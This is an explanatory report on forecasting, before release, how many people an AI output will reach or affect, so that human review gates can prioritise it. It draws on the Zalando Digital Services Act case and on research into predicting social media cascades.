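# Estimating how many people a single AI output will affect before it is released

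## Reach, exposure and effect: what has to be forecast

AI systems produce far more outputs than people can check. An output is a single answer, text, image, piece of code, or action taken through a tool, such as sending an email. The European Commission lists OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as having an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. If each user received one answer a month and each answer took one minute to review, reviewing them all would take about 16,600 people working full time. Actual use is surely much heavier, and this estimate covers only one product in one region.

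Most AI outputs affect one person or nobody, but a few affect very many people, such as a paragraph that a news agency sends to hundreds of papers or a change to code that thousands of programs share. One proposal for human oversight is therefore to have reviewers focus on the outputs that will affect the most people. To do that before any harm occurs, someone has to estimate, before release, how many people each output will affect, and it is not clear that anyone can.

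### Terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI system write a leaflet on how much paracetamol to give a child. The leaflet's reach is the number of people it gets to, directly or through others who pass it on or build on it, counting each person once even if they read it twice. A father who picks it up in the shop and a mother who finds a copy on a school's website both count.

People are exposed to an output when they encounter it, and affected when it changes something for them, whether or not they saw it. If a medicine leaflet gives the wrong dose, a father who reads it but never acts on it is exposed but unaffected, while a child who swallows that dose is affected without reading the leaflet. Exposure and effect differ most for code and for actions taken through tools. Hardly anyone reads the code of a payment system, but a fault in it affects everyone whose payment fails as a result.

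An advance forecast, called "ex ante" in the research literature, uses only what people know before release. For a tweet, *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists the text, images, links and hashtags, the poster's profile and number of followers, and the time of posting. An early-growth forecast, which some papers call "peeking", is made after release and uses data from the first minutes or the first shares. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a film's opening weekend, which has long been known to be a good guide to total takings. A distributor can use it to adjust the marketing, but by then it is too late to make a different film.

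A gate is a rule that holds an output back until someone has reviewed it. For example, the pharmacy chain could require a pharmacist to sign every leaflet before it goes to the printer. A tier is a class of expected impact that determines how much scrutiny an action receives. The chain might release shop notices without review, have one pharmacist read a leaflet for a single town, and have two read a national one.

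A gate has to use advance forecasts, because an unreleased output has no early growth to observe. Forecasts based on early growth are generally much better. Using only information available in advance, Martin and colleagues could explain less than half of the variation in the size of Twitter cascades, the chains of reshares that start from one post. Early growth is still useful for deciding whether to withdraw an output or widen a staged release, which starts with a small group and grows only if nothing goes wrong.

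### Counting the exposed afterwards: the Zalando judgment

Checking a forecast requires the true number. For reach, that number can be hard to get even after the event and when the company concerned has all the data. A court case about an online fashion shop shows why.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the Commission designates such a platform a "very large online platform", its operator must, among other things, assess and reduce the systemic risks of the service, undergo independent audits and open its data to researchers (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to Garot (2026), in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, the law uses this threshold because platforms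 with that many users can create or amplify risks to society as a whole.

In April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando, which by its count had more than 83 million recipients. Zalando sells its own stock and lets outside sellers use the same site. Only the outside sellers' part makes it an online platform under the Act, so the relevant number was how many people had been exposed to information from those sellers. Zalando put this number at about 30 million, well below the threshold. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025 in Case T-348/23. Both figures appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025).

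Zalando calculated its number by scaling its total audience according to the value of what outside sellers sold through the site. The court rejected this method because people are exposed when they visit, whether or not they buy, as the law firm A&L Goodbody explains in *Zalando v Commission* (2025). The European Commission's staff had taken the same view in *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), which counts merely scrolling over search results as exposure.

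A share of sales can be very different from a share of people. Thirty million is 36 percent of 83 million. Suppose that each product a visitor looks at has a 36 percent chance of coming from an outside seller, independently of the others. The visitor's chance of exposure is then 36 percent after one product, 59 percent after two and 99 percent after ten. If every visitor looked at just two products, about 49 million people would be exposed, which is above the threshold. Real views are not independent, since some people only ever look at one brand, but the true number was probably much closer to the Commission's than to Zalando's.

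Nobody measured how many of Zalando's visitors saw information from outside sellers. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same item, the site showed a single product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing an option such as a size. Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' information from those who had not, so the court held that the Commission could treat all of them as exposed. The official figure of 83 million is best read as an upper bound, used because there was no better number. According to A&L Goodbody, the court would have let Zalando count only the people actually exposed if Zalando had had a reliable way to identify them.

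The rest of the counting involves choices too:

- Operators may ignore very short visits, and they set the minimum anywhere from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando chose 10, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*.
- They may not leave out people who never registered, bought nothing, refused cookies or came through an app.
- They should count a person with a phone and a laptop once, but the European Commission adds that the Act gives them no permission to track people in order to do it.
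- They do not all count the same thing. The European Commission prints two figures for the professional network LinkedIn, 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, and nobody can add people to visits. In 2025 OpenAI published an EU figure that, as Euronews (2025) reported, covered only people who used ChatGPT's search function.

Garot points out that the court tolerated overestimates, since designation depends on passing a threshold and not on the exact number, whereas an underestimate would defeat the purpose of the law. The same reasoning can apply to a gate, which has to determine whether an output falls above or below a threshold. An overestimate wastes a reviewer's time, while an underestimate lets a fault reach many people.

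The law is not settled. Zalando has appealed, and Peers still listed the appeal as pending in October 2026. In two cases that Meta and TikTok brought over their supervisory fees, the General Court ruled that the Commission must set a single counting method in a binding act, and the Commission has appealed. These disputes are all about counting the people exposed. The Act does not require a count of how many of the 83 million were affected, for instance by buying something dangerous, which would be even harder to establish.

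### When a review is worth its cost

A head count is only one of the things that decide whether a review makes sense. Let p be the chance that an output is faulty, h the harm that a fault does to each person it affects, N the expected number of people affected, and q the chance that a review catches the fault. Without a review, the expected harm is p × h × N. A review removes the fraction q of that harm, and it costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay to outputs that had nothing wrong with them. So the basic gate rule is to review when

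p × h × N × q > c

with harm and cost in the same unit.

Suppose a retailer's AI system writes texts about refund rights, and 2 percent of them contain an error that costs each customer who relies on it €5. A specialist catches four in five of these errors, at a cost of €40 per text reviewed. A review then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × €5 × 0.8 = €0.08 for each customer who relies on the text, so it breaks even at 500 customers. Reviewing a reply to one customer would cost €40 to prevent 8 cents of expected harm, while reviewing the same text for a help page that a million customers rely on would prevent €80,000 of expected harm.

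Reach is a good guide here because p and h stayed fixed while N changed, but it does not measure either of them. If a million people see a joke caption, and a mistake in it does each viewer a tenth of a cent of harm in annoyance, a review with the same p and q prevents €16 of harm, less than its €40 cost. If a dosing instruction goes to a single hospital patient, and a mistake in it does €50,000 of harm, the same review prevents €800 of harm and is well worth its cost. Ranking outputs by reach alone works to the extent that they differ more in how many people they affect than in how likely they are to be wrong and how bad that would be.

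Zalando made much the same complaint about the EU's threshold. On its corporate website, it argues that it checks everything before it goes online, and reports that in a little over five weeks in 2023 it received 414 notices about partners' products, two of which led to the removal of content. In the terms of the gate rule, p is tiny even if N is large. User notices are a weak measure of p, though, since shoppers report only what they notice. The court accepted a threshold that tracks risk less closely, holding that a head count was not a manifestly inappropriate criterion because a marketplace of that size can put dangerous or illegal products before a significant part of the population. That standard is reasonable for a law that sorts a few dozen companies, but a gate that sorts millions of outputs with too few reviewers would waste much more by ignoring p and h.

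N in this rule should be the number of people affected if the output is faulty, which may differ from the average reach of all outputs. If alarming false claims spread further than dull true ones, for example, that average underestimates N. The formula also adds up harm person by person, so it misses cases where a fault is worse because it affects everyone at once. And when the number of reviewers is fixed, reviewing one output means leaving another unreviewed, so it makes more sense to rank outputs by p × h × N × q per minute of reviewing time and work down the list until the time runs out.

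### Why the typical case is the wrong thing to forecast

Before release, N is a guess about a very lopsided distribution, though this report has so far treated it as a known number. Suppose the retailer's system writes 1,000 texts, of which 999 reach ten people each and one reaches a million, and for simplicity that everyone reached is affected. The median reach is 10. The total is 1,009,990, so the mean is about 1,010, which is far from the reach of any single text. The largest text accounts for 99 percent of the total. This is an extreme example of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large cases make up much of the total.

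With the break-even point at 500 customers, a manager who assumes that every text is typical (N = 10) reviews nothing and misses the one review worth €80,000. A manager who assigns every text the mean (N = 1,010) reviews all 1,000 texts, spending €40,000 to prevent about €80,800 of expected harm. This is better than reviewing nothing, but nearly all of the benefit comes from one review. A manager who could identify the text with the large N in advance would get that benefit for €40.

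The value of a forecast therefore lies in picking out the tail, and the usual ways of scoring forecasts can hide whether it does. A forecaster who predicts "ten people" every time is right for 999 texts out of 1,000 but useless for a gate, because the base rate, the share of all outputs that belong to the target class, is only one in a thousand. Two more informative measures are recall, the share of target items that a forecaster flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are targets. Suppose a forecaster flags 50 of the 1,000 texts and has an 80 percent chance of including the large one. The expected precision is only 1.6 percent, but the 50 reviews cost €2,000 and prevent about €64,000 of expected harm, so the gate is well worth running. Fifty texts picked at random would have a 5 percent chance of including the large one and would prevent about €4,000 of expected harm. When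 reviews are cheap compared with the harm in the tail, a gate can work well despite many false alarms, but not with low recall.

The same point affects how to read published results. Zhou and colleagues note that forecasting whether an item will pass some threshold is easier than forecasting its exact popularity, and a gate needs only the threshold forecast. But accuracy on such a task can be inflated. Martin and colleagues examined a model whose developers had credited it with "high accuracy" at spotting viral tweets, and found that a naive baseline did extremely well on the same task. Another common score, R², is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, from 0 to 1. It is harder to inflate in this way, but it does not directly measure how many of the largest cases a given cut-off would catch.

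Real data are less extreme than the example of one text in a thousand, but they are still heavy-tailed. Zhou and colleagues fitted power laws to the most popular Twitter hashtags, posts on the Chinese network Weibo, and physics papers, measuring popularity by uses, reposts and citations respectively. In a power law, the frequency of items of size x is proportional to x raised to a negative exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The exponents were 1.92 for Twitter, 2.04 for Weibo and 2.79 for the papers. On the usual reading, hashtags with more than ten times a given number of uses are only about 8 times rarer than hashtags with more than that number. The factor is about 11 for Weibo posts and about 60 for physics papers.

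An ideal power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite mean. The world's population limits real reach, so its mean is finite, but the average of any sample still jumps whenever a new largest case turns up. Last year's average reach may therefore be a poor estimate of this year's. These collections count reshares and citations, not people affected, and the distribution may well be different for an AI system that answers users one at a time. For outputs that people pass on or build on, a gate should be designed for a few cases to account for most of the reach, and the forecast has to identify those cases before release.

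This report uses nine cases to test whether anyone can forecast how many people an output or action will affect: retweets on Twitter; Facebook photos and Reddit memes; AI-built web pages shared on X; software package names that AI systems invent for many users; Meta's review queues; the impact forecasts behind US federal rules; the Macondo oil well; the CrowdStrike update of July 2024; and the rules that decide which of an AI agent's actions need approval. Some measure how good forecasts of spread are, and others show what happens when an estimate of impact determines how closely people review something. The report includes several cases that have nothing to do with AI because regulators and engineers have sorted actions by expected impact for much longer than AI developers have.

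## Retweets on Twitter: forecasting before a post is made

Twitter (now X) was a favourable place to test advance forecasts because researchers could see who posted what, how many followers they had, how their earlier posts had done and how far each new one spread. If forecasts do poorly there, they will probably do worse where less data is available. Martin and colleagues could not explain more than half of the variation in how far posts spread. The unexplained part may reflect information that a better-equipped forecaster would have, or luck that nobody can forecast. More work on forecasting would help a gate only in the first case.

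### Who posts matters far more than what they post

Martin and colleagues started with all tweets from February 2015 that contained a link, and counted their retweets until the end of March. They filtered out spam and kept only links to 100 popular English-language sites, among them the New York Times, YouTube and Amazon. This left 852 million tweets by about 51 million users, with 1.8 billion retweets, or about two per tweet on average. Fewer than 3 percent of the tweets were retweeted by ten or more users. Martin and colleagues describe forecasting the number of retweets without taking a logarithm or transforming it in any other way, so the few tweets with very many retweets strongly affect their scores.

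Retweet counts also understate how many people see a post. That number may well be easier to forecast than retweets, because an account's follower count is known before it posts and determines much of the initial audience.

The researchers gave their models several kinds of advance information:

- **Content:** the linked site, its subject category, the time of posting, a spam score, and one of 100 topics, chosen from the words in the linked page's title.
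- **Author:** the number of followers, of accounts followed and of past tweets, the age of the account, and the author's usual topic. They worked out the topic from the titles of the lists in which other users had filed the author.
- **Past success:** the average number of retweets for the last 200 tweets containing the same link, and for the author's own last 200 tweets.

They trained random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week, so the forecasts were for tweets posted after the training data.

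| Information used | R² on the test week |
| --- | --- |
| Content and topic | close to 0 |
| The same, plus the link's past success | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author | close to 0.2 |
| The same, plus the author's topic and past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

The last row covers 183 million tweets, which drew more than two-thirds of all the retweets. Once the author's record was included, neither the content information nor a measure of how well the tweet's topic fitted the author's usual one made an appreciable difference. The author's past average alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the information combined.

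This limitation is more serious for a gate than the figure of 0.48 suggests. If nearly all of the forecast comes from the author's record, all of an author's tweets get nearly the same forecast. A gate built on it would select every tweet from popular accounts for review and none from the rest. That may still be a sensible policy, but it would not identify which one of a newspaper's thousand posts will spread widely.

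The content information was coarse, however, because a site, a category and a title did not show how the tweet was worded. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, isolated wording by finding pairs of tweets in which the same user had posted the same link in different words. They kept pairs posted within 12 hours of each other by users with more than 5,000 followers. To check that timing was not distorting the comparison, they looked at pairs with identical wording and found that the two retweet counts were close on average.

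The task was to pick the tweet in each pair that got more retweets. Guessing would be right half the time. The 106 human participants averaged 61.3 percent, and the researchers' classifier got 65.6 percent on new pairs. Wording therefore has some effect, but these scores overstate how well retweets can be forecast, because the researchers kept only the pairs with the largest differences.

Language models have not obviously improved on this. The best result on the same kind of task in *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) was 66.5 percent, from a system in which a language model proposes rules about wording and a statistical model weighs them. The study used DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, which were no longer among the strongest by late 2026, so a current model might do better.

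### Missing information and luck

To separate the two sources of error, Martin and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows everything relevant about a post before its release. Even this forecaster's R² has a ceiling:

R²(max) = 1 − E[Var(S | X)] / Var(S)

S is the size of a cascade, and Var(S) is its variance over all posts, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. X is everything anyone could know about a post in advance, which the paper calls "skill" and which includes the appeal of the content and the standing of the author. Var(S | X) is the variance that remains among posts with the same X, and E[…] averages that remaining variance over all posts. The ceiling would be 1 if posts with the same X always had cascades of the same size, because no variance would remain, and 0 if X made no difference, because the remaining variance would equal the total.

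Suppose half of all posts come from Ana, whose posts get either 0 or 20 retweets, and half from Ben, whose posts get either 20 or 40, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. Each author's posts have a variance of 100, and all the posts together have a variance of 200, so the ceiling on R² is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. A forecaster who doesn't know who wrote a post can do no better than predict 20 every time, which gives an R² of 0. Learning the author's name would supply the missing information and raise the R² to 0.5, and the remaining half of the variance is due to luck.

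Nobody can observe Var(S | X) for real tweets, because each tweet goes out only once. The best score so far only shows that the ceiling is at least that high. Martin and colleagues argue that the ceiling is probably not much higher, since a single coarse feature did almost as well as all their features combined. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because their features may all leave out the same information, such as whether a joke is funny or what else is in the news that day. They say that they cannot rule out better features or models.

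### Music Lab: the same songs in eight histories

An experiment ten years earlier had got around the problem by creating several histories. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and zero downloads.

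The worlds produced different hits. The researchers measured unpredictability by the average difference in a song's share of all downloads between two worlds. Social influence increased it: the difference was larger than between random halves of the independent group, who chose without seeing download counts. It grew further in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Social influence also made the hits bigger, with popular songs taking a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the independent group.

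A song's quality, measured by its popularity in the independent group, did affect its success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Measured by share of downloads, the best songs were the least predictable. This is a problem for a pre-release gate, which can easily rule out outputs with little chance of spreading but also has to identify which of the promising ones will become popular.

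The worlds had identical songs and indistinguishable audiences, so more information about either could not have removed the differences. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and media attention add to it. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

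The experiment shows that luck of this kind exists and can be large even when the starting conditions are identical. It does not give a ceiling for Twitter, because it involved downloading songs rather than retweeting links.

### How small differences grow

A simple model of spreading, called a branching process, helps explain why. Suppose that each person who shares a post leads R others, on average, to share it too. The original poster counts as 1, the next round adds R people, the round after that adds R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

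1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R = 0.90 the expected size is 10, and with R = 0.95 it is 20, so an error of about 5 percent in estimating how contagious a post is changes the forecast by a factor of two. The formula becomes even more sensitive as R approaches 1, and at 1 or above the sum is limited only by the size of the population.

The averages understate the difference. The table below assumes that the number of people who reshare from each sharer follows a Poisson distribution. This is the usual choice when many followers each have a small, independent chance of resharing.

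| | R = 0.90 | R = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected size | 10 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of size | 30 | 87 |
| Posts that nobody reshares | 41% | 39% |
| Posts that reach a size of 100 or more | 1 in 57 | 1 in 24 |
| Posts that reach a size of 1,000 or more | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 660 |

Each column shows the effect of luck, since about four in ten posts with exactly the same R don't spread while a few become large. Comparing the columns shows why missing information matters to a forecast. The two kinds of post have almost the same outcomes in most cases, but the second is about 150 times as likely to reach a size of 1,000.

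Luck matters less for an account with a large following. If a post at R = 0.90 gets 1,000 direct reshares on average, each starts a small cascade, and good and bad luck largely cancel out across them. The expected total is then about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, or 10 percent. An error in R does not cancel out, because it affects all 1,000 cascades in the same direction. If R were actually 0.95, the expected total would be 20,000.

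Simulations by Martin and colleagues show both effects. They built an artificial network of 7 million users in which, as on Twitter, a few users have very many connections. Posts spread like an infection, with a fixed chance of passing along each link. They ran 8 billion cascades, 1,000 for each combination of starting user and contagiousness, so they could directly measure how much outcomes varied under identical conditions.

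When all posts were equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were, R² reached 0.93 at settings that reproduced Twitter's average cascade size. Posts in this version differed only in which user started them, so knowing that user was enough to predict most of the variation in cascade size. When contagiousness varied by just 15 percent around its average, R² dropped to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the true value for every post. The authors think this is probably because more variation produces more highly contagious posts, whose outcomes are both larger and more erratic.

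They then went back to equally contagious posts but gave the forecaster only a noisy estimate of how contagious the posts were. When the typical error of the estimate rose from 20 to 30 percent, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6. Real posts differ in contagiousness and nobody knows it exactly, so both problems apply. An error of 30 percent also seems optimistic for judging how appealing an unpublished post will be.

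The simulated values of R cannot be used directly in the formula above. Martin and colleagues define contagiousness as the chance of passing a post along a link times the average number of links. In their simulation, a contagiousness of 0.2 or 0.3 produces a Twitter-like average cascade size of about 3, whereas the formula would give at most 1.4. The simulated cascades are larger because well-connected users start more than their share of them and are also more likely to receive a post that is spreading. The simulated network leaves out many features of a real one, including tight clusters of friends and limited attention, so the exact ceilings are not very reliable. The steep fall from small errors is more believable, since the simple formula produces it too.

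### Why a respectable R² can miss the largest cascades

Large cascades are rare. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, followed more than a billion news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter over a year. Only about 350,000 of them, roughly 1 in 4,000, got more than 100 retweets. These large cascades ranged from broadcasts, in which most people reshared directly from one big account, to long chains passed from person to person, with every mixture in between. Most were nearer to the broadcast end, which fits with the author's record being so useful for forecasting. That record is least informative for the long chains.

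A forecast can have a good R² and still miss the largest cascades. Suppose celebrities write 100 of 10,000 posts and get 1,000 retweets on each. Unknown users write the other 9,900, of which one gets 10,000 retweets and the rest get none. A forecaster who knows only each group's average predicts 1,000 retweets for every celebrity post and about 1 for every other post. This forecast has an R² of 0.50, slightly above the best Twitter result, but it ranks the post with 10,000 retweets below all 100 celebrity posts and level with the 9,899 posts that nobody shared.

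If that one post had received few retweets, the same forecaster would have scored a perfect 1. R² depends on squared errors, so a few outliers can determine the score when it is computed on raw counts. Taking logarithms first reduces this problem, but the score then mostly reflects how well the forecaster distinguishes between ordinary posts.

The same forecasting rule can look poor or excellent depending on how its accuracy is measured. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, reused the 2015 Twitter data to test a single rule based on each tweet author's past average. The rule left 60 percent of the variance unexplained, as measured by R² on the log-transformed sizes of all cascades. But it could be described as "extremely accurate" when judged by how well it separated successes from failures in a selected part of the data.

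R² can also understate how useful a forecast is. Suppose half of all posts have R = 0.90 and half have R = 0.95, and a forecaster knows which are which. The R² of this forecast is only about 0.006, because chance variation in cascade size is much larger than the difference between the two groups' average sizes, 10 and 20. Yet reviewers who checked only the more contagious half would see more than 99 percent of the cascades that reach a size of 1,000.

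For a gate, the more useful measure is the share of the largest cascades that reviewers would catch in the time they have. As a rough guide, if forecasts and outcomes both followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.48, reviewing the top 1 percent of posts by forecast would catch about half of the largest 0.1 percent of cascades. That is about 50 times as many as reviewing the same number of posts at random would catch. Reviewing only the top 0.1 percent of posts by forecast would catch about 15 percent of them. Real cascades would probably be harder to catch, because the most contagious posts also spread the most erratically.

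The basic gate rule remains valid despite luck because it multiplies harm by the *expected* number of people affected, so a forecast only has to be right on average, not for each post. Twitter forecasts can meet this standard. Martin and colleagues report that an earlier model by Bakshy, Hofman, Mason and Watts (2011) had an R² of only about 0.34 for individual cascades, while its predicted and actual averages agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98. A gate using such a forecast would allocate reviews sensibly given what anyone could know. Most of the reviewed posts would still spread little, and some of the largest cascades would start from posts that were reasonably left unreviewed.

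### Would better models and data close the gap?

These results are old, and there is some reason to think that more data and stronger models will improve on them. The best R² for Twitter cascades rose from about 0.34 in 2011 to 0.48 in 2016, and software can now easily analyse in detail content that a topic label summarised badly in 2015.

*Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (Singh, Majumdar and Kumar, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the reply. The researchers collected 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands and combined reactions, comments and shares into one score, counting a comment as 5 reactions and a share as 10. Their model used the text, the images, the timing and how far each post departed from the brand's usual style, and predicted the logarithm of that score with an R² of 0.818.

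Most of this came from knowing the brand, which alone gave an R² of 0.688. R² is the share of total variation a model explains, and brand explains much of the variation in a sample that runs from IKEA to small furniture makers. Information about the post explained about 40 percent of the remaining variation, so content was far more useful here than on Twitter. But Singh and colleagues tested the model on posts by the same brands it had trained on, which is easier than forecasting for an unfamiliar account. Even then, if they used natural logarithms, the model's typical error was a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. That may be accurate enough for planning a furniture campaign, and it would be useful in a release gate for ordinary posts. It is not evidence that anyone can identify the rare post that will spread far beyond a brand's usual audience.

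Results are much weaker for accounts that the models did not see in training. On such accounts, *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) reported an R² of 0.267 for likes and 0.162 for shares. Shares were the hardest kind of engagement to forecast and are the closest to a cascade. Adding detailed coding of the videos' content to follower count and video age raised R² by 0.056 to 0.078. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) found that forecasts from content alone also did poorly for memes, and *The Single-File Test* (2026) had little success in forecasting the reach of X posts about AI-built web pages.

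None of these studies reports what a gate would catch. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It forecasts which Reddit posts will be "viral", meaning roughly the top tenth within each of ten communities. The model's inputs were each post's title, text, community and time of posting, along with the topics that had surged on Wikipedia in the previous week. The Wikipedia topics were meant to supply missing information about what the public cared about, but they barely improved the forecasts.

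The model ranked a random viral post above a random ordinary one 84 percent of the time, but at the standard cut-off it flagged only 2.7 percent of the viral posts. With a lower cut-off, chosen on separate data, it flagged 53 percent of them, and 32 percent of its flags were correct. Reviewers would then have to read 16 percent of all posts, and would find about 3.3 times as many viral posts as they would by reading the same number at random. A pre-release check could make good use of this if each review takes little effort.

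The test was easier than a real gate's task in two ways. First, Somvanshi and colleagues split their posts at random between training and testing, so the model trained on posts from the same period as those it had to forecast. Second, they counted 1 post in 10 as viral, while only about 1 in 4,000 cascades in Goel and colleagues' data had more than 100 retweets. If the model kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate at that rarity, only about 1 flag in 900 would be correct. The true figure would be better if extreme cases stand out more clearly than merely popular ones, but nobody has shown this for forecasts made before release.

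## Facebook photos and Reddit memes: forecasting from the first shares

Once a post has started to spread, the speed of its first reshares and the people who make them predict its final reach better than anything known before release. By then, though, some people have already seen the post. How useful these forecasts are for oversight depends on how soon they become reliable and how many people have yet to see the post at that point.

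### Will it double?

*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied public photos that people and organisations uploaded to Facebook in June 2013. It followed each photo for 28 days and kept the 150,572 that had at least five reshares. Together these had 9.2 million reshares.

The researchers first needed a question that avoided two familiar scoring problems. Outliers dominate the errors when a model forecasts exact sizes, and "no" is nearly always the right answer when it forecasts whether a cascade will become large. Nobody watching new posts knows which ones will become large, so the researchers couldn't solve the second problem by studying only large cascades. Instead, they took all cascades that had reached k reshares and asked whether each would end up larger than the group's median final size. About half do, by definition, so guessing is right about 50 percent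 of the time for every k.

On Facebook, this is the same as asking whether the cascade will double. Cascade sizes there roughly followed a power law with an exponent α of about 2. Under such a law, the share of cascades with at least k reshares that go on to reach size x is

(k / x)^(α − 1)

With α = 2, this share is one half when x = 2k, so the median cascade with at least five reshares ends up with ten.

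After seeing five reshares, the researchers' model was right 79.5 percent of the time. When it only had to tell the top quarter of cascades from the bottom quarter, it was right 92.6 percent of the time. Accuracy rose as the model saw more reshares, even though a model that has seen 50 reshares has to forecast the next 50 rather than the next five. But the rise was small. In the slides that Cheng and colleagues presented with the paper, the chart covering 5 to 100 observed reshares has an accuracy axis that ends at 82 percent.

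A gate requires much more than a forecast of whether a post will double. Under the same power law, 1 in 200 cascades with five reshares reaches 1,000. A forecast of doubling that is right 80 percent of the time raises that chance only to 1 in 125 if it contains no other information about later growth. The real forecasts probably contain some, but the first few reshares were much less useful for picking out the bigger cascades among photos with at least 1,000 reshares than among photos with at least 100.

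Cheng and colleagues also looked for a point after which waiting for more reshares stops improving the forecast, and found none. Among cascades that reached at least 100 reshares, accuracy rose steadily through the hundredth. Waiting longer also exposes more people, so anyone using such a forecast to decide on a review has to weigh accuracy against exposure, with no natural stopping point in the data.

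### Timing matters most

The researchers also trained separate models on each kind of information, again after five reshares:

| Information used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of views and reshares | 78.0% |
| The people who reshared | 73.0% |
| Shape of the cascade and links between resharers | 67.1% |
| The original poster | 63.7% |
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |

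Only the last two rows come close to an advance forecast, though the information about the poster included how many people had seen the photo by the fifth reshare. The content information was much coarser than what a current model could provide. Software guessed, for example, whether a photo showed food, a landmark or overlaid text, and counted emotional words in the caption.

A photo's reshares were more likely to double if the first ones came quickly, and if they came directly from the original post rather than from other reshares. Forecasts were right more than 80 percent of the time for photos from pages (the accounts of companies, celebrities and other public entities), but slightly less than 70 percent for photos from ordinary users. The spread of a page's photo depends more on one large audience, which probably makes it easier to forecast.

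These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers divided photos from the same month at random between training and testing. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared random splits with time-ordered ones for seven models. On citations of physics papers, the models' errors were 38 to 151 percent larger when the test data came from a later period. The effect varied between datasets, so it is hard to say how large it would be for Facebook photos.

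### Copies of the same photo

People often upload the same photo many times, which let Cheng and colleagues hold the content fixed. They found 983 groups of identical photos, with 38,073 uploads in total. Within a typical group, one or a few copies got most of the reshares. The average Gini coefficient was 0.787, on a scale where 0 means all copies do equally well and a value close to 1 means one copy gets everything. A group of 40 copies would have about this coefficient if one copy got 81 percent of the reshares and the other 39 split the rest equally.

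As in Music Lab, identical content had very different success, but luck didn't explain all of the difference. The uploaders had different audiences and posted at different times, and the largest cascade in a group was more likely to start from an early upload than a late one. Early growth after release also made much of the difference predictable. Given the early growth of ten randomly chosen copies of a photo, a model picked the one that would spread furthest 49.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing.

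A reviewer who sees only the photo cannot know which copy will spread widely. But if the fault is in the photo itself, one review is enough for all the copies, and the relevant number is their combined reach. Cheng and colleagues treated each cascade separately, so their results don't show how well anyone could forecast that total.

### From doubling to a final count

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, forecast the final number of retweets directly. Their model uses only the time of each retweet and the number of followers of each person involved. It estimates how contagious a tweet is by dividing the retweets so far by the number of followers who have had time to react. In its simplest form, the forecast of the final count is

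S + r × W / (1 − r × m)

S is the number of retweets so far, r is the chance that a follower retweets, W is the number of followers who have not yet had time to react, and m is the average number of followers a retweeter has. The product r × m is the number of further retweets each retweet leads to, which is R in the branching process described earlier.

Suppose a tweet has 100 retweets, and its poster and retweeters have 200,000 followers, of whom 120,000 have had time to react. Then r is 100/120,000, or 1 in 1,200, and the remaining 80,000 followers should add about 67 retweets. If retweeters have 600 followers on average, each retweet leads to an average of 0.5 more. Counting those later retweets raises the 67 to about 133, so the forecast is 233 in total. The full model also gives recent retweets more weight and accounts for tweets attracting less interest as they age.

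On Twitter data from 2011, Zhao and colleagues forecast each tweet's final retweet count with a median error of 25 percent after ten minutes and 15 percent after an hour. For a quarter of tweets, the error after an hour was more than 30 percent. Errors this low are easier to achieve than they look, because the final count includes retweets that happened before the forecast. If 60 percent of the retweets have already happened, an error of 15 percent of the total is 37.5 percent of the remaining retweets. Zhao and colleagues also tested only tweets that got at least 50 retweets, and made no forecast until the fiftieth.

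The model also ranked tweets well. Ten minutes after posting, its top 500 included 78 of the 100 tweets that ended up with the most retweets. The test covered roughly 90,000 tweets, so reviewers could have found those 78 by reading about 0.6 percent of the total. When r × m is 1 or more, the formula has no finite answer and the model makes no forecast, but a reviewer could treat that as a warning. For one of the most retweeted tweets in the data, r × m was 1 or more for the first 70 minutes.

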